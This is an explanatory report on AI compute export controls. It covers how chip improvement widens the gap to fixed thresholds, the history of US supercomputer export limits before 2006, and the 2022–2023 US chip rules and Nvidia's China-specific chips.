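# Whether a lead in AI computing power can last as chips improve

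## What a compute advantage is and how improving chips change it

A country or company has a compute advantage when it can put more computing power, or compute, into training or running AI systems than its rival can. Analysts measure compute in chips, operations, or operations per second. The size of the advantage is given by the compute ratio, which is the leader's compute divided by the rival's. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That is a ratio of roughly seven to one.

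The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly for military reasons. Many supporters of the policy are also motivated by the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If AGI arrives within a few years, the side with more compute may develop it first and may be able to run more of it.

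However, chips improve every year while a numerical limit stays the same. When a government first bars exports above a certain speed, the rule may cover only the best chips available. A few years later, a chip at that speed can be one that no leading developer would choose for a new model. Whether this helps or hurts the government depends on what it wanted the limit to achieve.

### What AI chips do

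An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and using the model means multiplying and adding those numbers. AI chips are processors that do many thousands of these operations at a time. Nvidia's are the best known, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, supplies it with the weights. Without HBM, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes HBM as the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

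Training sets a model's weights. A developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or practice problems through the model, and software adjusts the weights a little after each batch. As of December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate of the computation used to train a model was about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10^26), for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a year to do that many calculations at 30% of their peak speed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also assumes 30% in a similar calculation.

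Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute per answer than training the model. But popular models give many answers, and Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that inference already used most AI compute. A developer with more compute can therefore use it for a larger training run or to operate more copies of a finished model. Researchers also use compute for experiments that lead to better training methods.

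US chip rules use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak speed in tera-operations (trillions of operations) per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 peaks at about 990 tera-operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is close to 15,800. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do in a second, so multiplying the two gives about the same score whichever bit length the seller quotes.

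Analysts prefer to measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same total peak performance. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, counts as about 0.3 H100e.

Both measures record peak arithmetic and ignore memory and the links between chips, so two countries with the same number of H100e could differ widely in how many AI agents they can run. Li (2026) estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its raw compute grew only 2.6-fold.

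### Export licences and the supply chain

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled good to a particular buyer abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the list of controlled goods and defines many of them by technical limits such as TPP. A company can ship chips below these limits to most buyers without a licence, but it must apply for one to ship chips above them. BIS may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

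Governments focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to restrict. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can use, while a chip is a physical object that only one owner can have. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute governable: large installations are easy to detect, sellers can refuse a buyer, anyone can measure the quantity, and very few companies control the supply.

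Of these properties, the concentrated supply chain matters most. As Epoch AI explains, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the HBM. TSMC depends on machines that print extremely fine circuit patterns with ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. The United States and several of its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and HBM as well as finished chips. Restricting equipment limits a rival's ability to make its own chips, which restrictions on finished chips cannot do.

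The case for using this position is that authoritarian governments should not lead in AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries hosting the world's AI data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. They fear that authoritarian governments in the lead would use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad, and would run a higher risk of catastrophic accidents because they tend to hide failures. But Sastry and colleagues warn that denying a country chips raises tension and gives it a strong reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. If it succeeds, the United States can no longer use chips to put pressure on it.

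### How the gap to a fixed threshold grows

A fixed threshold is a performance limit on exportable chips that stays the same while the frontier advances. Suppose that a government sets one at the level of today's best chip, and that the performance of the best chip doubles every d years. After t years the frontier stands above the threshold by a factor of

2^(t/d)

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of 1.43 years for Nvidia's data-centre chips, or growth of about 62% a year. At that rate, the gap is about 4.3 times after three years and 11 times after five. If a threshold starts below the frontier, its initial gap is multiplied by the same factor, so a threshold set at a quarter of today's best performance leaves a gap of 17 times after three years.

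Inverting the formula converts a performance ratio into a lag in years. A chip with a quarter of the frontier's performance is two doublings behind, or just under three years at this pace. A chip with a tenth of the frontier's performance is nearly five years behind.

The gap is sensitive to d. If performance doubled only every 2.5 years, the gap after five years would be a factor of 4 instead of 11. The formula compares the frontier with the best chip the rival may import. Once the rival's own factories make chips that exceed the threshold, the gap depends on those chips instead. From then on, if the rival's best chip doubles in performance every r years, the ratio of the leader's best chip to the rival's changes by a factor of 2^(t/d − t/r) over t years. The ratio grows when the leader's chips improve faster and stays constant when both sides improve at the same rate, even if the rival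 is far behind.

### Why a limit on each chip does not cap the total

Four chips that each have a quarter of a frontier chip's performance can, in theory, do as many operations per second as that one chip. A rule that limits the performance of individual chips does not stop anyone from buying four.

In practice the buyer pays more, as Epoch AI's sales data show for the H100 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits and sell in China. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, costs around $12,000 and draws 400 watts. An H100 costs around $25,000 and draws 700 watts. To match one H100 in peak performance, a buyer needs between six and seven H20s, which together cost about $80,000, roughly three times as much as the H100, and draw about 2,700 watts, almost four times as much.

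The burden of networking is harder to quantify. During training, each chip handles only part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others. Adding chips means more traffic, more cables and switches, more parts that can fail, and more time that chips spend waiting for each other. Builders can partly overcome these problems. For example, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, uses optical links to join 15,488 of its chips into one cluster, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

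So if a rival's chips are limited in performance, it needs more of them, and more money and electricity, to reach the same total compute. How much this holds the rival back depends on how much of each it can spare, and China has plenty of electricity. But total compute is performance per chip multiplied by the number of chips, and a shortage of chips can be as limiting as weak ones. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two and finds that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its computing capacity at about 7% of that of the largest American one. Huawei could in principle close that gap by making more of its weaker chips, but restrictions on chipmaking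 machines and HBM limit how many it can make.

### How fast the world's AI computing capacity is growing

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing faster than the performance of any single chip. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) estimates that this total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. It suggests that the slowdown may be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

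Growth in computing power comes from both better chips and more chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer models were more powerful. If the average chip sold improves by 62% a year, as frontier chips do, the number sold has to grow only about 1.5-fold a year for computing power to grow at the worldwide rate of 2.5-fold a year. A country that could not buy chips above a fixed performance threshold would get no help from better chips, so it would have to buy 2.5 times as many chips each year as the year before to keep its share of the world's new compute.

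This pace also means that a rival's existing stockpile quickly shrinks as a share of all compute. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the compute ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. A government that tightens its rules today can therefore still affect most of the compute that will exist in a year. Stockpiled chips can remain useful for years, though. Among leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

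### Three aims of control

If a government wants the largest lead it can get, a fixed threshold is enough. The government sets the threshold once and enforces it, and the gap widens as its own chipmakers improve their chips. In exchange, those companies lose more sales every year, because a growing share of what they make exceeds the threshold.

A government may instead want a steady lead, with its companies still selling to the rival and the rival still depending on them. That requires a rolling threshold, which rises with the frontier. If officials want a ratio of four and revise the threshold once a year, the ratio drifts up to 6.5 before each revision. If they wait three years, it reaches 17, and the rule has in effect become a fixed threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such limits at least once a year, because a limit can become too strict as well as too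 loose.

The government's hardest aim is to keep the rival below some absolute level of capability, such as AGI or a model that could help design a biological weapon. This gets harder over time for two reasons. First, each dollar buys more compute. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years. Second, researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, so training a model to a given level of performance takes less compute. If compute per dollar doubles every p years, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every a years, then after t years the cost of reaching that capability falls to 2^(−t/p − t/a) of its original value, and any limit meant to keep the capability out of reach has to fall with it.

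The table gives a worked example for each of the three aims. The threshold is a quarter of today's frontier, and the example for the absolute ceiling is a capability that costs $1 billion in compute today. The last column uses the illustrative assumption that better methods halve the compute needed every year.

| Years from now | Best chip (today's best = 1) | Gap under a fixed threshold of 0.25 | Rolling threshold that keeps the gap at 4 | Cost of the capability, cheaper compute only | Cost with better methods as well |
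|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 0.4 | $760 million | $380 million |
| 3 | 4.3 | 17 | 1.1 | $435 million | $54 million |
| 5 | 11 | 45 | 2.8 | $250 million | $8 million |

Under the rolling threshold, the rival can buy a chip as good as today's best in less than three years. A government can accept this if it cares only about the ratio, but not if it worries about what today's best chips make possible.

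A lead can widen even as the rival passes the level that the government hoped to deny it. Say the leader has 100 units of compute and multiplies them by 2.5 each year, while the rival has 20 and doubles them. After three years the leader has about 1,560 and the rival 160. The ratio has grown from 5 to nearly 10, but since early in the third year the rival has had more compute than the leader started with. When Sastry and colleagues ask how far progress undermines control of compute, they likewise distinguish the compute needed for a particular level of capability, which falls over time, from the compute needed to stay at the frontier, which rises. Limits on compute can therefore still determine who leads long after they have stopped preventing a rival from building a given model.

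Export rules are also poorly suited to enforcing an absolute ceiling, because they affect only new sales. Under a fixed threshold, a rival that buys the same number of permitted chips every year still adds to its stock, and licensing decisions cannot remove chips already in data centres. Holding the ceiling would require limiting how the rival uses the chips it has, through a declining cap on training compute that is lowered as methods improve. The rival would have to accept this cap or have it imposed.

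## Supercomputer export limits before 2006

The United States has tried before to keep rivals below an absolute level of computing power. It restricted supercomputer exports so that the Soviet Union, China and others could not use the machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes or detect submarines. From 1991 it set the limit as a computing speed, which it raised nearly a thousandfold between the end of 1993 and January 2002.

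### From a list of machines to a speed limit

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949. Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed official approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Few supercomputers existed, and American companies made nearly all of them. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study commissioned by the US government, found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained a supercomputer. The Soviet Union's most powerful computer in series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million floating-point operations per second, while the American Cray-1 of the 1970s could perform 160 million.

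Personal computers ended this blanket control. Manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many dealers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department freed models such as the IBM PC-XT for export. Meanwhile, Japanese companies had begun to build supercomputers, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. At first they used a list of about ten named machines, but the industry changed too quickly for this to work well. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS.

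In 1990 CoCom adopted Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a measure of computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP combined the speeds of a computer's processing elements, adjusted them for the number of bits in each number, and took some account of how fast data moved inside the machine. Like TPP today, it was a theoretical peak that depended only on the hardware. But CTP rated a whole computer, which might contain many processors, while TPP rates a chip.

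In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell practically nothing to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. Most of the later argument was about the limit for tier 3, which contained China, Russia, India and 47 other countries.

The successive thresholds in the table come from three sources: Goodman and colleagues; the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress; and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The first two rows show the speed at which the government counted a machine as a supercomputer. The later rows show the speed above which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a licence. Military buyers had lower limits until August 2000, starting at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996. Some changes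 took effect months after the date shown.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous threshold |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | new measure |

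The limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in eight years, doubling about every ten months. The performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips now doubles more slowly, every 1.43 years. But 190,000 MTOPS is only 0.19 tera-operations per second, while one H100 performs about 990, although on numbers with fewer bits.

Adjusted Peak Performance replaced CTP in 2006. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, and gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers. The change also loosened the limit. GAO found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that 28 of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

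### The range in which a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining over these numbers with a method. They started from three conditions: some important military task must require a supercomputer, a hostile country must be capable of carrying out that task, and governments must be able to control the machines in practice. They used these to derive a lower and an upper bound for any sensible threshold.

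The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot keep from a rival. This is the faster of the best Western machine that is too common to control and the best machine the rival already has. Whether a machine is controllable depends on its size, age and price, how many the maker has sold, whether it sells through dealers, and how easily a customer can add processors. Companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Upgrades were an especially awkward problem because owners of some machines could add processors without the manufacturer knowing. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold a computer with two processors for $128,000 and a version with 18 for $1.2 million. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model like this one became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once a second-hand market had developed.

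The upper bound depends on what militaries do with computers. Each application needs a minimum speed to produce useful results. Codebreaking, for example, is not useful if it takes so long that the message no longer matters. The upper bound is the lowest of these minimum speeds that is above the lower bound. A higher threshold would allow exports of computers fast enough for an application that the government could have protected.

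In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of research and weapons-design applications needed around 7,000 MTOPS or more, and a group of operational uses, including defence against anti-ship missiles, needed around 10,000 or more, so a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would have protected both. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, the government would begin to lose the ability to protect the first group within about two years and the second within five.

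The minimum computer speed an application needs tends to fall over time, because programmers find better algorithms. The lower bound keeps rising, so it eventually passes the minimum speed of every existing application. Each time it passes one, the upper bound moves to the next application on the list. This can hide the loss, because officials can still point to a range in which a threshold would work. The range disappears only when no important application is left above the lower bound, or when the fastest computers are hardly faster than the uncontrollable ones.

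Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that export controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. They found many military applications, but few that were extremely important, likely to be pursued by a hostile country, and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

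### How ordinary processors and clusters raised the lower bound

Developing and manufacturing a leading microprocessor cost billions of dollars, and only sales of personal computers and workstations could recover that cost. Supercomputer builders therefore began to use the same processors as those machines, in larger numbers. Workstation makers also began to build multiprocessor machines, and by 1995 the performance of these machines had grown a hundredfold in the three years since most of the makers had entered that market.

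Countries under export controls could also buy these processors. India installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, but under safeguards that kept its scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by such conditions and by the price of foreign machines, built their own supercomputer, the Param, from commercially available Western processors. Russian and Chinese institutes built machines from similar parts. By 1995 these machines were generally slower than the Western computers that anyone could buy, so the Western mass market set the lower bound.

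By the autumn of 2000, a single mass-market processor was due to reach 6,100 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). This was 31 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991, and close to the 1996 limit. In August 2000, the Clinton administration set the threshold at 28,000, just above the 26,000 it expected from an eight-processor computer early the next year. The threshold was moved regularly to keep up with ordinary computers, not to keep a rival a set distance behind the frontier.

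Clustering was a more direct way round the limit. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a task over a network, each of which can be well below the threshold. In 1995 the networks were the weak point, with 10 to 100 times less capacity and longer delays than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on problems that divide into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and poorly on weather prediction, where the processors constantly exchange results. Goodman and colleagues found that few of the programs they reviewed gained much speed beyond about a dozen machines, so they did not use clusters to set the lower bound.

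Five years later, builders had used readily available parts to make clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines could not work. Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that people in countries such as China and India knew how to build clusters, but running one was harder than building it.

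Government departments still disagreed in 2002 about how much clustering mattered. The State Department thought that clusters had made effective control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. Both could be right, depending on the task, because clustering had raised the lower bound a lot for problems that divide easily but much less for others. A single MTOPS figure could not show this difference.

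### What happened to the overtaken applications

Once ordinary computers are fast enough for an application, export controls can no longer deny a rival the hardware for it. Goodman and colleagues suspected in 1995 that this was already true of most military applications, or would be by 2000. The design of the F-22 fighter, for example, did not strictly need a supercomputer. GAO later counted 172 military applications that American users had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). By 2002, computers at or below the new export limit of 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

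These figures cover the computers that Americans used, and Defense officials told GAO that engineers use whatever speed is available, so the figures do not show how much rivals gained. A 1998 Energy Department study, summarised in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), found that the value of faster computers to a nuclear programme depends heavily on data from past tests. China's programme stood to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned testing. A new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on personal computers, so the limits offered little protection against that.

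### Objections to the decontrols

GAO was not convinced that the government had to raise the limits so quickly. In 1998 it criticised the 1995 Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and for not examining what hostile countries could do with them. It also found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that foreign supply was an outdated test because markets were now so open. Its concern was whether anyone could stop American machines from reaching a rival, whereas GAO had looked at whether the rival could buy an equivalent machine from someone else.

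The answer matters more for a large server with few customers than for a workstation that thousands of dealers sell. The 2002 increase concerned large servers, and GAO had the stronger case. The administration had told Congress that ten companies would make 32-processor servers close to 190,000 MTOPS widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one. The forecast had come from manufacturers, who wanted the higher limit. In 2001 the Commerce Department received just 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and it approved 15. The evidence suggests that the government raised the limit early, though computers were clearly heading towards that level of performance.

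### Diverted machines

Relaxing the controls quickly reduced the number of sales that officials examined. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, which was often hard in China.

In the best-known case, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, obtained IBM computers without the required licences. GAO reported 17 computers, while McLoughlin and Fergusson reported 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre in the same town. In 1997 a military research institute in Changsha, China, reportedly acquired a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor, also without a licence.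 The computer went back to the United States that November.

These are only the cases that came to light, and the checks were weak. China did not agree to inspections until 1998, and in January 2002 about 700 had still not been done, including some for computers that no longer needed controlling. An inspector could confirm that a machine was where it should be but usually not what it was computing. But when GAO asked US agencies for evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines, the agencies could provide none.

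### How AI chips differ

In the 1990s, as now, a few companies made the best processors, and almost all of them were American or used American designs. This did little to help control exports, because the same processors went into millions of ordinary computers. Today TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and most of them go to data centres, so governments have fewer sellers and buyers to watch. But the number of chips is still very large by the standards of 1995, when companies doubted they could track more than a few thousand machines. A single frontier training run can now use tens of thousands of chips.

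Today's controls also cover more of the supply chain. India could get around the supercomputer limits by buying ordinary Western processors and connecting them. A country that tries this with AI chips faces controls on the chips themselves and on the HBM and equipment it would need to make its own. Unless consumer chips become a good substitute for AI chips, mass-market hardware will not surpass the limit as it did in the 1990s.

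Demand for computing power also differs. A weapons designer in 1995 needed a machine fast enough for a particular calculation. Designers did take on larger problems as computers improved, but the same machine could still do the original calculation. Companies competing to build the best AI model can use nearly all the compute they can get, so the amount they need to keep up grows with the supply. Someone who wants a model with one fixed capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, is in a position closer to the weapons designer's, because easily obtained chips will eventually be sufficient.

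## The US chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

In the 1990s the United States raised its limit on computer exports whenever ordinary machines caught up with it. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a different approach for certain key technologies. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) describes the earlier policy as a "sliding scale" that aimed to keep the country only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited that year's sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary's capabilities over time.

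A fixed threshold suits this aim because the gap grows without any further decision. BIS issued one three weeks after the speech, but had to rewrite it a year later because Nvidia had designed two chips that Chinese companies could still buy.

### The October 2022 rule

BIS justified the controls mainly on military grounds. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send such chips to China, and BIS said it would normally refuse. Because TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, BIS also extended its authority to certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment.

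A chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. The first was a score of at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later named TPP. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 tera-operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or with 600 on 8-bit numbers. If its score differs between bit lengths, the highest counts. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, which doubles their advertised speed, but BIS told exporters not to count the doubling.

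The second test was interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions together. BIS excluded the connection between a chip and its memory from this total.

Nvidia's A100, then two years old, only just met both tests, with a TPP of about 4,990 and a bandwidth of exactly 600. The new H100 had a TPP of about 15,800, so the TPP threshold started at roughly 30% of the frontier.

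The bandwidth test was meant to identify chips suitable for training large models, because training depends on fast links between chips. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so a chip with a bandwidth below 600 didn't need one, whatever its TPP.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower interconnects (400 gigabytes per second for the A800). Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the processors were otherwise almost identical to the originals, although Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, so Chinese companies could buy a chip that equaled the best in the world by the US government's measure of performance.

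Slower interconnects make training less efficient, but programmers can compensate by having chips exchange less data or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that BIS put too much weight on interconnect speed and too little on what a buyer could do with many weaker chips. It adds that the test was easy to evade, since a manufacturer could understate a chip's bandwidth or sell a chip whose bandwidth the customer could change later.

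The two chips stayed legal until October 2023, a year after the first rule. BIS later defended imposing that rule without much notice by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Because the bandwidth test left the two chips legal, those buyers had about twice that long to stockpile AI chips.

### The October 2023 rule

BIS then dropped the bandwidth test and kept the limit of 4,800, which alone was enough to stop sales of the A800 and H800. It also added a limit on performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits). The purpose, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), was to "preempt future workarounds".

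The density limit in the new rule also covers smaller chips that would fall under the TPP limit. An H100 has a die of about 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19. If Nvidia made a chip a quarter of the size with the same circuits, its TPP would be about 3,950, below the TPP limit, and a customer could buy four of them. But its density would still be about 19, so the new rule would cover it. To get under the density limit, a manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same computing power, which makes that computing power more expensive.

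The table shows how the limits apply to a data-centre chip bound for China. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the lower tier covers less powerful chips that could still train large AI systems.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, which BIS normally refuses |
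| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which decides within 25 days whether to require a licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which decides within 25 days whether to require a licence |

CSIS describes the change as a cut in the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower figure applies only to chips that are also dense. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370, which is above 1,600 but just below 2,400. Its die is as large as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, just below 3.2. Under these limits, Nvidia could sell it without a licence or a notification.

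Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around the limit that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." An official at BIS likewise promised to keep adjusting the controls as technology changed, so neither was relying on the threshold alone.

BIS also faced the opposite problem: a fixed limit would gradually cover chips of no military interest. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800, so that the rule would not "increasingly control" them as they improved. This exemption allowed officials to leave the limit unchanged, whereas in the 1990s they had responded to better consumer hardware by raising the limit for every computer. However, the exemption's ceiling is also fixed. In 2023 only a small number of gaming chips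 exceeded it and required a notification, but more will do so with each generation.

### How fast Nvidia's chips have improved

To measure the pace of improvement, Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre processors, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They used Nvidia's documents where possible and hardware databases otherwise. They fitted an exponential curve to each characteristic, once for all the chips and once for the best chip of each year.

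| Characteristic | Annual growth, all chips | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62% | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years | 8.45 years |

Performance on 32-bit numbers doubled every 1.67 years. Performance on 64-bit numbers doubled every two to four years, depending on the type of chip, and has recently fallen in Nvidia's best models because AI does not need that much precision.

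Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. After five years at these rates, a new chip would do about 11 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an old one but read its memory only 2.8 times as fast. A threshold that keeps a country on old chips therefore puts it much further behind in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth.

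Arithmetic speed may not keep doubling every 1.43 years. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used their 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Nvidia then added 16-bit circuits and, a year later, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, which together raised performance roughly tenfold, a step it cannot repeat. Epoch AI, which studied a wider range of manufacturers and counted the specialised circuits separately, found growth of only 36% a year, or a doubling time of about 2.25 years.

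Recent chips fit the slower estimate better. Between the H100 of 2022 and the B300 of 2025, 16-bit performance rose from about 990 to 2,250 trillion operations per second, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Most of that gain came from putting two dies in one package. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the long-run trend will continue, because much of the recent progress comes from larger packages and number formats with fewer bits, and both have limits.

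The figures are also theoretical peaks. Nvidia quotes speeds that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats, and real workloads run slower still. This affects comparisons between chips less than estimates of what a single chip can do, but the ratio between two chips' speeds can still vary by workload.

### The gap between the best chip and the best exportable one

Del Sozzo and colleagues also compared the TPP of the B300, the best Nvidia chip in their data, with that of the best Nvidia chip China could buy under each set of rules. The ratio was 3.54 under the 2022 rule and 23.6 under the later limits as they stood in January 2025. It returned to 3.54 once the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers.

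The calculation uses each chip's highest TPP. The B300 performs 14,000 tera-operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 14,000 × 4, or 56,000. The H200 performs about 990 on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 15,800, and the H20 performs about 148, for a TPP of 2,370. Dividing 56,000 by these figures gives a gap of about 3.54 for the H200 and 23.6 for the H20. The gap for the 2022 rule is the same as for the H200 because the best chip that rule allowed was the H800, and the H800 and H200 both have the arithmetic performance of an H100.

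The B300's score depends heavily on its 4-bit arithmetic. Most chips score about the same at every bit length because halving the bit length doubles their speed, but the B300 is 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. At 8 or 16 bits it scores only 36,000, and the gaps shrink accordingly.

| Chip | Tera-operations per second at 16 bits | TPP under the rule | Score at 16 bits | B300's advantage in TPP | B300's advantage at 16 bits |
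|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 2,370 | 23.6 | 15.2 |
| H200 | 990 | 15,800 | 15,800 | 3.54 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 56,000 | 36,000 | 1 | 1 |

The 4-bit arithmetic multiplies both gaps by 1.56. The rest of the H200's gap comes from the B300's second die, which adds a factor of 2, and the higher speed of each die, which adds a factor of about 1.14. Two H200s would therefore nearly match one B300 at 16 bits.

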